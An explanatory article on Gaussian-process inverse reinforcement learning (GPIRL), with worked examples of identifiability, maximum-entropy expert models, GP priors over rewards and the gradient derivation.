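# Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning: learning nonlinear rewards with kernels

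## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does a Gaussian process add?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, such as a car's positions on a highway and what its driver did at each moment. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation so that the driver's actions make sense as an attempt to collect high numbers over time. Gaussian-process IRL methods treat this unknown reward function as a draw from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. This lets the reward depend on the situation in nonlinear ways, and the methods also estimate which measured properties of the situation matter.

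Two 2011 papers founded the approach. Levine, Popović and Koltun presented an algorithm they named GPIRL in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Qiao and Beling's method, in the other paper, works from preferences between actions.

A learner could copy the driver's actions directly, without inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the reward instead, arguing that it describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better to new conditions. For example, highway traffic differs on every trip, so a car that blindly repeats the expert's trajectory will soon crash.

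### Rewards, policies and values

Most IRL work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $r(s)$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a robot in a corridor of three cells, whose floors are white, blue and green in that order. At each time step it can move left, move right or stay, and its moves always succeed. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on green and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The discounted return of a run is

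$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t),$$

so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$) of the same reward now. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from there onwards. Under the best policy the green cell has value $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, the blue cell $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the white cell $8.1$. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards:

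$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

On the blue cell, the Q-values are 9 for moving right, 8.1 for staying and 7.29 for moving left. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot moves right until it reaches green and then stays.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a known reward, while IRL infers the reward from behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem: given measurements of an agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment, determine the reward function that it is optimising. In Levine and colleagues' version, the algorithm receives the MDP without its reward, a set of demonstrations (paths of states and actions) and a set of features. A feature is a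 measured property of a state that the reward may depend on, such as the floor colour or the distance to the nearest police car.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three sources of the problem: a constant reward, such as zero, makes any behaviour optimal; rescaling a reward leaves the behaviour unchanged; and the observed behaviour may be too uninformative to separate two rewards that differ in substance.

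That last source is the most serious, because two rewards with the same optimal policy in one place can have different optimal policies in another. Suppose the robot's reward were 0.9 on blue, and still 0 on white and 1 on green. The optimal policy in the corridor would be the same: go right, then stay on green. An observer therefore cannot tell from the corridor whether blue floor is worthless or almost as good as green. Now put the robot on a blue cell in another building, with nine white cells between it and the nearest green one. If blue is worth 0, the robot should walk to green, for a return of about 3.49, since staying earns nothing. If blue is worth 0.9, it should stay, for a return of 9 against about 4.39 for walking.

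Perfect data would not settle the matter either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Their expert is slightly random: it maximises the return plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping its choices varied, and so takes better actions more often without always taking the best one. For an observed policy $\bar\pi$ they let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and prove that any function $v$ on the states, chosen at will, yields a reward

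$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

under which $\bar\pi$ is optimal and $v$ is the value function. A count of unknowns makes the result plausible. With three cells and three actions the reward consists of nine numbers. The policy supplies only six independent ones, because the three action probabilities in each cell must sum to one. Three numbers stay free, one per state. In words, the observer cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

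Levine and colleagues seem to contradict this when they remark that a complete stochastic policy determines the reward uniquely. Their reward depends only on the state, so the corridor has three unknowns and six known numbers. Cao and colleagues give conditions on the environment under which such action-independent rewards can be recovered up to a constant. The constant stays unknown because adding the same amount to every reward does not change the policy. So in suitable environments, an observer who has the entire policy can determine the reward up to a constant, but a handful of demonstrations provides much less information than the entire policy.

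The leftover constant does not affect which behaviour is optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent whose fixed personal reward is added to a different known reward in each task, and shows that two personal rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. Rescaling the personal reward can now change the optimal behaviour, because it changes the balance with the known task reward. Varying the environment also reduces the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises the ambiguity for the most common models of expert behaviour, and how far a real demonstrator may depart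 from each model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

An IRL method that works from one environment therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. According to Osa and colleagues, early work mostly used such margin criteria, and later work mostly used the maximum-entropy principle. Gaussian-process methods add a prior that favors rewards with similar values in states with similar features. The ambiguity remains, because when two rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not change that.

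### Where linear rewards fail

The simplest way to use features is to make the reward a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$, where $x$ is the vector of a state's $d$ features. Abbeel and Ng assumed this form and obtained an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Linear rewards also generalise to new states, since the weights are enough to compute the reward of any state whose features are known.

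The form breaks down when one feature changes the meaning of another. One of the driving tasks of Levine and colleagues shows it well. The driver on a simulated three-lane highway goes as fast as possible, but avoids exceeding double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Reduce this to two yes-or-no features, $x_1 = 1$ for driving fast and $x_2 = 1$ for being near police. Away from the police, fast must beat slow:

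$$w_1 > 0.$$

Near the police, slow must beat fast:

$$w_2 > w_1 + w_2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w_1 < 0.$$

No pair of weights satisfies both. A large penalty on being near police does not help, because it lowers the rewards of the fast and slow states by the same amount and cancels out of the comparison.

A designer who foresees the problem can add a third feature, the product $x_1 x_2$, and give it a negative weight larger in size than $w_1$. Linear IRL then works again. Levine and colleagues concede that they would expect the older methods to do about as well as GPIRL when good features already form a linear basis for the reward. But the designer has to know in advance which features to add. Twenty features have 190 pairwise products, and the candidates also include triples and thresholds such as "two car-lengths" and "double the speed".

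Other methods learned nonlinear rewards before GPIRL. Osa and colleagues trace nonlinear rewards back to boosting methods, which build a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, and neural-network versions existed by 2010. Both grew out of the margin approach. Levine and colleagues objected that the margin-based methods that construct nonlinear features assume an optimal expert, and presented GPIRL as the first method, to their knowledge, to combine a nonlinear reward with a probabilistic model of an expert who makes mistakes.

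### Gaussian processes from scratch

A Gaussian process is easiest to understand in ordinary regression. Suppose for now that we could measure the reward of a few states directly and wanted to predict it for the others.

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, defines a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here there is one random variable for each feature vector $x$, namely the reward $f(x)$ at that point. Two ingredients specify the whole process: a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the rewards at $x$ and $x'$. The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

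$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The variance $\sigma_f^2$ controls how large the rewards tend to be. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one has to move in feature space before the reward can change much. Two states one length-scale apart have rewards with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three, where the reward of one state carries almost no information about the reward of the other.

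The kernel thus defines a prior over functions, which describes which rewards are plausible before we see any data. We can see what the prior assumes by plotting a sample from it. To draw one, we pick a few hundred points, fill a matrix with the kernel's value for every pair, and sample a random vector from the Gaussian with that covariance matrix. The plot is a smooth random curve, and a shorter length-scale makes it wigglier.

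Now add data: $n$ measured rewards $y$, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances among the measured points, and $k_*$ the vector of covariances between those points and a new point $x_*$. Conditioning the Gaussian on the data gives another Gaussian for the reward at $x_*$, with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

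A single noise-free measurement shows how these behave. Let $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and let the measured reward be 2. One length-scale away, the predicted mean is 1.21 and the variance is 0.63. Three length-scales away, the mean has fallen to 0.02 and the variance has risen to almost exactly 1, its prior value. Far from the data, then, the prediction returns to the prior mean, and the high variance indicates that it is uncertain. The measured values $y$ appear in the mean but not in the variance, which depends only on where the measurements lie.

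A linear reward with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a special case of a GP, whose kernel is an inner product of the two feature vectors. The squared-exponential kernel also corresponds to a linear model, but one with infinitely many basis functions. We never have to write these functions down, because the calculations use only $k(x,x')$. This kernel solves the police problem because its covariance matrix for the four combinations of fast or slow and near or far is invertible, so the posterior mean can pass through any four rewards.

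A Gaussian process (GP) gets its flexibility from its kernel. Duvenaud warns in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a GP's generalisation properties. A recent review by Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), still lists kernel choice among the fundamental limitations of GP regression, along with the computation needed for large data sets and the errors introduced by Gaussian assumptions.

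The adjustable settings of the kernel, here $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ along with the noise level $\sigma_n$, are its hyperparameters. The usual way to set them is to maximise the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood: the probability of the data under given hyperparameters once the unknown function values have been averaged out. For GP regression it has a closed form,

$$\log p(y|X) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log |K + \sigma_n^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

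where $X$ stands for the measured inputs. The first term scores the fit to the data and the second penalises complexity. Two noise-free measurements at neighbouring points show the trade. Compare a kernel with a long length-scale, under which the two values have a correlation of 0.9, with one so short that they are independent, both with unit variance. If the measurements are 1 and 1, the long length-scale has about 3.7 times the evidence of the short one. If they are 1 and −1, the short one wins by a factor of about 3,500. A flexible kernel allows for many possible data sets and so has to spread its probability thinly. It loses to a more rigid kernel whenever the rigid one would have expected the data that actually turned up.

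This is why using the evidence to choose settings helps avoid overfitting. Rasmussen's (2022) lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, plot an example in which a shorter length-scale fits the data almost exactly, yet the evidence does not favour it. The textbook chapter gives a similar example, using data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Shortening the length-scale to 0.3 reduces the best-fitting noise to 0.00005, because the curve bends to pass through every point. Lengthening it to 3 raises the noise to 0.89, because the curve can no longer follow the signal. The evidence is clearly higher for the original settings than for either alternative.

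When there are several features, the kernel can have a separate length-scale for each, so fitting it can remove the influence of irrelevant features. This is called automatic relevance determination (ARD). Rasmussen and Williams used such a kernel to predict a torque in a robot arm from 21 measurements of joint position, velocity and acceleration. Their GP had a standardised squared error of 0.011 on test data, compared with 0.075 for linear regression.

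### No one ever measures a reward

Each of the 44,484 training examples in the robot-arm data set had a measured torque, but demonstrations contain no measured rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore lacks the vector $y$ used in the formulas above, and without it we cannot compute the posterior mean or maximise the closed-form evidence.

The demonstrations contain actions, which give only indirect evidence about the reward. When the corridor robot steps from blue to green, the observer learns that moving right probably had a higher Q-value than staying or moving left. Each of those Q-values combines the rewards of all the cells the robot might visit afterwards. One observed step therefore gives an inequality on a combination of rewards across the state space, with some allowance for error if the expert is fallible. GPIRL treats the rewards as unknowns to be learned and connects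 them to the data by assuming that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value (the maximum-entropy likelihood).

The missing measurements also make the result awkward to grade. Comparing the learned rewards with the true ones would penalize harmless differences, such as an added constant or a change of scale, so Levine and colleagues grade behaviour. Their score, the expected value difference (EVD), compares the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. It is the expected discounted return of the first minus that of the second, both computed under the true reward. Zero is the best possible score, and a higher score means a greater loss of return. They compare deterministic policies, even though GPIRL assumes a random expert, because scoring random policies would have been unfair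 to the competing margin-based methods, which do not model that randomness.

A method can have an EVD of zero even if it has learned the wrong reward. In the corridor, a learner that wrongly values blue floor at 0.9 still walks to green, so its EVD is zero. To catch such errors, Levine and colleagues add a transfer test, which computes the learned reward's EVD in four new random environments with the same kinds of feature but no demonstrations. In the building with the long white passage, the mistaken learner stays on its blue cell, collects no true reward and has an EVD of 3.49.

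Both scores require the experimenter to know the true reward. That is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter wrote the reward, and possible with human drivers who have a stated policy to follow. When people pursue their own goals, the experimenter has no known true reward to compare against.

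## How is the reward fitted when only actions are observed?

GPIRL searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations probable under its model of the expert and is plausible under the Gaussian-process prior. The probability of the demonstrations takes the most work to compute, because each action depends on rewards the expert expected to collect much later.

### From rewards to action probabilities

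The model of the expert comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). In an environment without randomness, it gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it, so a path whose total is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues get this formula by choosing the one with the highest entropy, which is the least committed to any particular path.

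Levine and colleagues use a step-by-step form of the model, which two "soft" Bellman equations define:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The first is the ordinary equation for Q-values. The second differs from the ordinary one, in which $V(s)$ is the largest Q-value. The log of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum: it exceeds the largest Q-value by at most the log of the number of actions. The probability of an action is then

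$$P(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big),$$

and these probabilities sum to one because of how $V$ is defined.

In the earlier three-cell corridor, suppose the reward is 1 on green and a robot that moves into a wall stays where it is. Solving the equations gives soft values of 18.1 for green, 16.6 for blue and 15.5 for white. On blue, the soft Q-values are 16.32 for moving right, 14.96 for staying and 13.96 for moving left, so the modelled expert moves right 74% of the time, stays 19% of the time and moves left 7% of the time. The probability of moving right from white and then right from blue is 43%.

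These values are higher than the ordinary ones (10, 9 and 8.1) because they include a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The modelled expert is the slightly random one from Cao and colleagues, with the weight $\lambda$ on the bonus set to 1. Because this weight is fixed, the scale of the reward affects how consistently the expert acts. If the green cell's reward were ten times larger, the expert would move right from blue more than 99.99% of the time. Rescaling a reward therefore changes the likelihood, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a consistent expert is evidence for large differences in reward.

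The model uses soft values because an exponential of the ordinary Q-values, which would also give a random expert, can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A directly, and the other two share a first road and then split. The two roads out of A have equal ordinary Q-values, so the direct route gets a probability of 50% and the others get 25% each. With soft values, the junction has a value $\log 2$ higher than a single route would give it, because two routes lead on from it, and each of the three routes gets a probability of one third.

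"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared the maximum-entropy model with one that uses ordinary Q-values, on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh covering more than 100,000 miles. Both models used rewards that were linear in the features of the roads. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual route, against 77.3% for the other model. The average log probability of a route was −6.85 against −7.91, so the actual routes were typically almost three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. It therefore predicted routes only slightly better but assigned much better probabilities, which matter more for GPIRL because it uses them to fit the reward.

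When the environment is random, the path formula makes the modelled expert risk-seeking, as Gleave and Toyer warn. Suppose a robot can stand still for a total reward of 0 or take a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chances. Weighting each path by its exponentiated reward gives the gamble a weight of $\tfrac12(e^3 + e^{-3}) \approx 10.1$ against 1 for standing still, so the modelled expert gambles 91% of the time. The soft Bellman equations avoid this because they average over outcomes before taking the exponential, so both Q-values are 0 and the expert is indifferent. Levine and colleagues introduce the model through the path formula but compute with the soft Bellman equations. That is the right choice for their grid experiments, where each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different direction.

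Multiplying the action probabilities along all the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and taking the log gives the likelihood of a reward:

$$\log P(\mathcal{D}|r) = \sum_i \sum_t \big( Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) - V(s_{i,t}) \big),$$

where $i$ runs over the demonstrations and $t$ over their steps. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a path is, but they do not depend on the reward, so they drop out.

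### Bringing in the Gaussian process

Levine and colleagues reject maximising this likelihood directly with each state's reward as a free number, because the resulting reward would probably lack meaningful structure and would not carry over to a new environment. Separate numbers for the cells of one corridor don't give a reward for a cell in another building, so the features and the kernel have to relate the cells to each other.

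GPIRL therefore learns a vector $u$ of rewards at chosen feature vectors $X_u$, the inducing points. These can be the feature vectors of all the states or of a subset. It also learns the kernel hyperparameters $\theta$, which consist of an overall variance and one relevance weight per feature. The joint probability of everything is

$$P(\mathcal{D},u,\theta|X_u) = \left[\int P(\mathcal{D}|r)\,P(r|u,\theta,X_u)\,dr\right] P(u,\theta|X_u).$$

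From right to left, $P(u,\theta|X_u)$ is the prior probability of the inducing rewards and the hyperparameters, $P(r|u,\theta,X_u)$ is the Gaussian process's distribution over the rewards $r$ of all states, given $u$, and $P(\mathcal{D}|r)$ is the maximum-entropy likelihood. The integral averages that likelihood over all rewards compatible with $u$.

The middle factor is the noise-free version of the regression formula, with $u$ in place of the measurements. It is a Gaussian with

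$$\text{mean} = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u, \qquad \text{covariance} = K_{rr} - K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{ur}.$$

Here $K_{ru}$ holds the covariances between all states and the inducing points, $K_{ur}$ is its transpose, $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and $K_{rr}$ holds those among all states.

In ordinary regression the likelihood is Gaussian too, so the integral has a closed form. Here it does not, because the reward enters the likelihood through the solution of the soft Bellman equations. Evaluating the integrand at a single $r$ requires solving an entire MDP, and the integral has one dimension per state.

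Levine and colleagues remove the integral by assuming that the middle Gaussian has zero variance. Each state's reward then equals its mean,

$$r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

They borrow this step from sparse GP regression, where it is called the deterministic training conditional. They argue that it suits IRL particularly well because anyone using the learned GP in a new environment would take the mean as the most likely reward anyway.

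The approximation leaves out uncertainty about the reward. In the earlier example with a single measurement, a state one length-scale from an inducing point with a reward of 2 has a reward with mean 1.21 and variance 0.63, but GPIRL uses exactly 1.21. If the expert chooses once between this state and one with a known reward of 0, the approximation gives a 77% probability of choosing the first, while averaging over the uncertain reward gives about 75%. The difference is small here but grows with the variance. Far from every inducing point, GPIRL uses a reward of almost exactly zero and does not account for the GP's uncertainty. If every state supplies an inducing point, $u$ already contains all the rewards and the approximation introduces no error.

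What remains to be maximised is

$$\log P(\mathcal{D},u,\theta|X_u) = \underbrace{\log P(\mathcal{D}|r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u)}_{\text{IRL term}} + \underbrace{\log P(u,\theta|X_u)}_{\text{GP term}},$$

and with $n$ inducing points the GP term is

$$-\tfrac12 u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u - \tfrac12\log|K_{uu}| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \log P(\theta).$$

Apart from $\log P(\theta)$, a prior on the hyperparameters, this is the formula for the evidence in GP regression. In regression the first term scores the fit to fixed measurements, but in GPIRL $u$ can vary, and the term pulls it towards zero and towards similar values at similar inducing points. The poster by Levine and colleagues still uses the regression label, "penalizes poor fit". Oh's lecture slides, *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the term better, as regularisation of $u$.

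GPIRL computes a MAP estimate of $u$ and $\theta$ together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) describes the training objective as an integral over all possible rewards, maximised over the hyperparameters alone. That integral would be the true evidence, which protects against overfitting. The objective GPIRL actually computes does not average over $u$, so it has only part of that protection.

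### The fitting loop

Choose the inducing points and starting values for $u$ and $\theta$. Then repeat:

1. Build the kernel matrices $K_{uu}$ and $K_{ru}$ from the current $\theta$.
2. Compute the reward of every state, $r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u$.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for this reward. This gives $Q$, $V$ and the modelled expert's policy, and hence the value of the objective.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to $u$ and $\theta$.
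5. Update $u$ and $\theta$ with a step of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent gradients. Stop when the objective no longer improves.

Fitting produces a kernel and a set of inducing rewards $u$. The rewards in a new environment are then $K_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}u$, where $K_{*u}$ contains the covariances between that environment's states and the inducing points.

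Step 3 is a loop. It starts with any values for $V$, computes $Q$ from them, computes a new $V$ from $Q$, and repeats until the values settle. They always do when $\gamma < 1$, because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 130 sweeps reduce the error a millionfold. This guarantee depends on discounting. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study experts who maximise their long-run average reward. The standard soft Bellman update no longer shrinks errors in this way for such experts, so the paper modifies the transition probabilities in the equations to restore the property.

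This inner loop can also take most of the computation. Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that most earlier methods solve the full forward problem repeatedly during learning, so inferring a reward takes much more computation than acting on a known one. GPIRL has the same structure. Arenz observes in *Inverse Optimal Control* that even the derivative of the likelihood requires the soft value function for the current reward, which rules the method out for continuous or high-dimensional state spaces unless something replaces step 3.

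### The gradient

Step 4 is done by counting state visits, even though the reward of one state affects the probability of actions throughout the environment.

Start with how $V$ responds to the reward $r(x)$ of one state $x$. Differentiating the two soft Bellman equations gives

$$\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial r(x)} = \sum_a P(a|s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial r(x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial r(x)} = \mathbf{1}[s=x] + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\frac{\partial V(s')}{\partial r(x)},$$

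where $\mathbf{1}[s=x]$ is 1 if $s$ is the state $x$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting the equations into each other repeatedly adds 1 for a visit to $x$ now, $\gamma$ times the probability of a visit at the next step, and so on. So $\partial V(s)/\partial r(x)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $x$ by the modelled expert, starting from $s$. Call it $M(s,x)$. This makes sense: if $x$ pays slightly more, a state gains in proportion to how often the expert will go from there to $x$.

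Each demonstrated step contributes $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ to the log likelihood. The derivative of this term with respect to $r(x)$ is the expected number of visits to $x$ after the expert's action, minus the expected number after an action drawn from the policy.

Suppose the only demonstration is one step from blue to green, and the search starts with all rewards at zero, so the modelled expert moves at random. After the observed step, the expert's expected discounted future visits are 2.025 to white, 2.7 to blue and 4.275 to green. If the policy had picked the action, they would have been 3 to each. The gradient is the difference, which is −0.975 for white, −0.3 for blue and +1.275 for green. The first update therefore raises the reward of green and lowers the other two, white most of all because the robot moved away from it. The three numbers sum to zero because adding a constant to all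 rewards does not change the policy.

Over a whole set of demonstrations the contributions add up to

$$g(x) = \frac{\partial \log P(\mathcal{D}|r)}{\partial r(x)} = N(x) - D(x),$$

the observed number of visits to $x$ minus an expected number. To calculate $D$, we run the modelled policy forward from a set of starting weights $\nu$:

$$D(x) = \nu(x) + \gamma\sum_{s,a}D(s)\,P(a|s)\,T(x|s,a), \qquad \nu(x) = N(x) - \gamma\sum_{s,a}N(s,a)\,T(x|s,a),$$

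where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the expert took action $a$ in state $s$. The subtraction in $\nu$ accounts for the fact that most demonstrated states are continuations of an earlier step and should not count as fresh starts. (For a recording that stops early, $\nu$ and even $D$ can be negative in places. In the one-step example, $\nu$ is 1 on blue and −0.9 on green, and $N - D$ gives the same three numbers as before.) When the policy matches the expert's observed action frequencies in every visited state, $D$ equals $N$ and the gradient is zero.

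Gleave and Toyer derive a simpler textbook version, in which $D$ is the expected discounted visits from the initial state. Their version requires both that the likelihood give later actions less weight and that the demonstrated transitions match the environment's probabilities exactly. If the environment is random, a finite sample matches them only approximately. The version above needs neither condition because it uses the known transition probabilities in place of the sampled successor states.

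From here the chain rule takes the gradient to the quantities that GPIRL adjusts. Since $r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u$, the slope of the full objective with respect to $u$ is

$$K_{uu}^{-1}K_{ur}\,g - K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

For a single hyperparameter $\theta_j$, write $\alpha = K_{uu}^{-1}u$ and let $\partial_j$ denote the derivative with respect to $\theta_j$. The slope is

$$g^\top\big(\partial_j K_{ru} - K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}\,\partial_j K_{uu}\big)\alpha + \tfrac12\alpha^\top(\partial_j K_{uu})\,\alpha - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(K_{uu}^{-1}\,\partial_j K_{uu}\big) + \partial_j\log P(\theta).$$

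The first part measures how changing the kernel would alter the states' rewards, and how those changes would affect the fit to the demonstrations. The rest comes from the GP term. Levine and colleagues published their own derivation and MATLAB code for the method.

Setting the slope for $u$ to zero reveals what the fitted reward consists of:

$$u = K_{ur}\,g.$$

The reward $u$ at an inducing point is a sum over all states of the remaining gap $g$ between observed and expected visits, weighted by the kernel. An inducing point gets a high reward if the expert visited similar states more often than the fitted policy predicts, even if the expert never visited the point itself. The prior always leaves some of the expert's preference unexplained, since if $g$ were zero everywhere, $u$ would be zero too.

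### Kernel functions as features

For a fixed kernel, GPIRL is a familiar method in a different notation. With $\alpha = K_{uu}^{-1}u$ as above, the reward of a state with features $x$ is

$$r(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,k(x,x_j),$$

where the $x_j$ are the inducing points. This is a linear reward with weights $\alpha_j$. Its features are the kernel functions, each of which measures how similar a state is to one inducing point. The part of the GP term that depends on $u$ becomes $-\tfrac12\alpha^\top K_{uu}\alpha$, a quadratic penalty on the weights. So fitting $u$ is maximum-entropy IRL with automatically constructed features and a penalty. The gradient for the weights is the observed total of each kernel feature minus the expected total, as in Ziebart and colleagues' linear method, minus the slope of the penalty.

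Because of this equivalence, a designer who placed similarity features around the state space by hand, with suitable widths, could get the same reward from older software. GPIRL's contribution is to learn the widths, one for each original feature, at the same time as the weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that, in environments without randomness, gradient methods can find the optimum of their likelihood for linear rewards. But Levine and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck in a local optimum when the kernel is also learned.

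Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) study the fixed-kernel case without a GP prior in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*. They start from the maximum-entropy principle, allow the reward to be any function the kernel can represent, and arrive at the same weighted sum of kernel functions. They model a mean-field game, in which each agent in a very large population responds to how all the others are distributed. They prove that the log likelihood is smooth enough for gradient ascent with a constant step size. In a traffic-routing game, their kernel reward reduced the error in the recovered policy by more than a factor of ten compared with a linear reward that had a similar number of parameters. The comparison favours kernels by design, because drivers in that game reverse their preferences depending on the state, the kind of interaction that linear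 rewards could not capture in the police example. Alkır and colleagues extend the approach to average rewards and also prove convergence. Neither paper addresses the harder problem of learning the kernel along with the reward.

### An example with two options

The balance between the two terms is easiest to see when there is only one decision. An expert chooses option A or B, receives its reward, and the episode ends, so each option's Q-value equals its reward. In ten demonstrations, the expert chooses A eight times and B twice.

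Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the reward gap. The model gives A the probability

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

so the log likelihood is $8\log\sigma(d) + 2\log(1-\sigma(d))$, with slope $8 - 10\,\sigma(d)$. This is observed minus expected choices of A. Maximum likelihood sets it to zero, which gives $\sigma(d) = 0.8$ and

$$d = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39.$$

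Now add a GP prior under which both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. The gap has a prior variance of $1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$, so the prior adds $-d^2/\big(4(1-\rho)\big)$ to the objective. The slope is zero when

$$8 - 10\,\sigma(d) = \frac{d}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If the options have nothing in common, $\rho = 0$ and the right-hand side is $d/2$. The solution is $d \approx 1.08$, where the left side is $8 - 7.46 = 0.54$ and the right side is $1.08/2 = 0.54$. If the options have similar features and $\rho = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $5d$ and the solution is $d \approx 0.40$, where both sides are about 2.0. A squared-exponential kernel gives two states a correlation of 0.9 when they are a little under half a length-scale apart.

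| Fit | Prior variance of the gap | Fitted gap | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no prior | 1.39 | 80% |
| Unit-variance prior, correlation 0 | 2 | 1.08 | 75% |
| Unit-variance prior, correlation 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 60% |

The likelihood depends only on the gap between the rewards, so the prior alone sets their overall level. It centres them on zero, with estimates of 0.54 and −0.54 under no correlation and 0.20 and −0.20 under a correlation of 0.9. The prior also keeps the estimated gap finite. If the expert had chosen A all ten times, maximum likelihood would make the gap infinite, whereas the uncorrelated prior gives a gap of 2.13.

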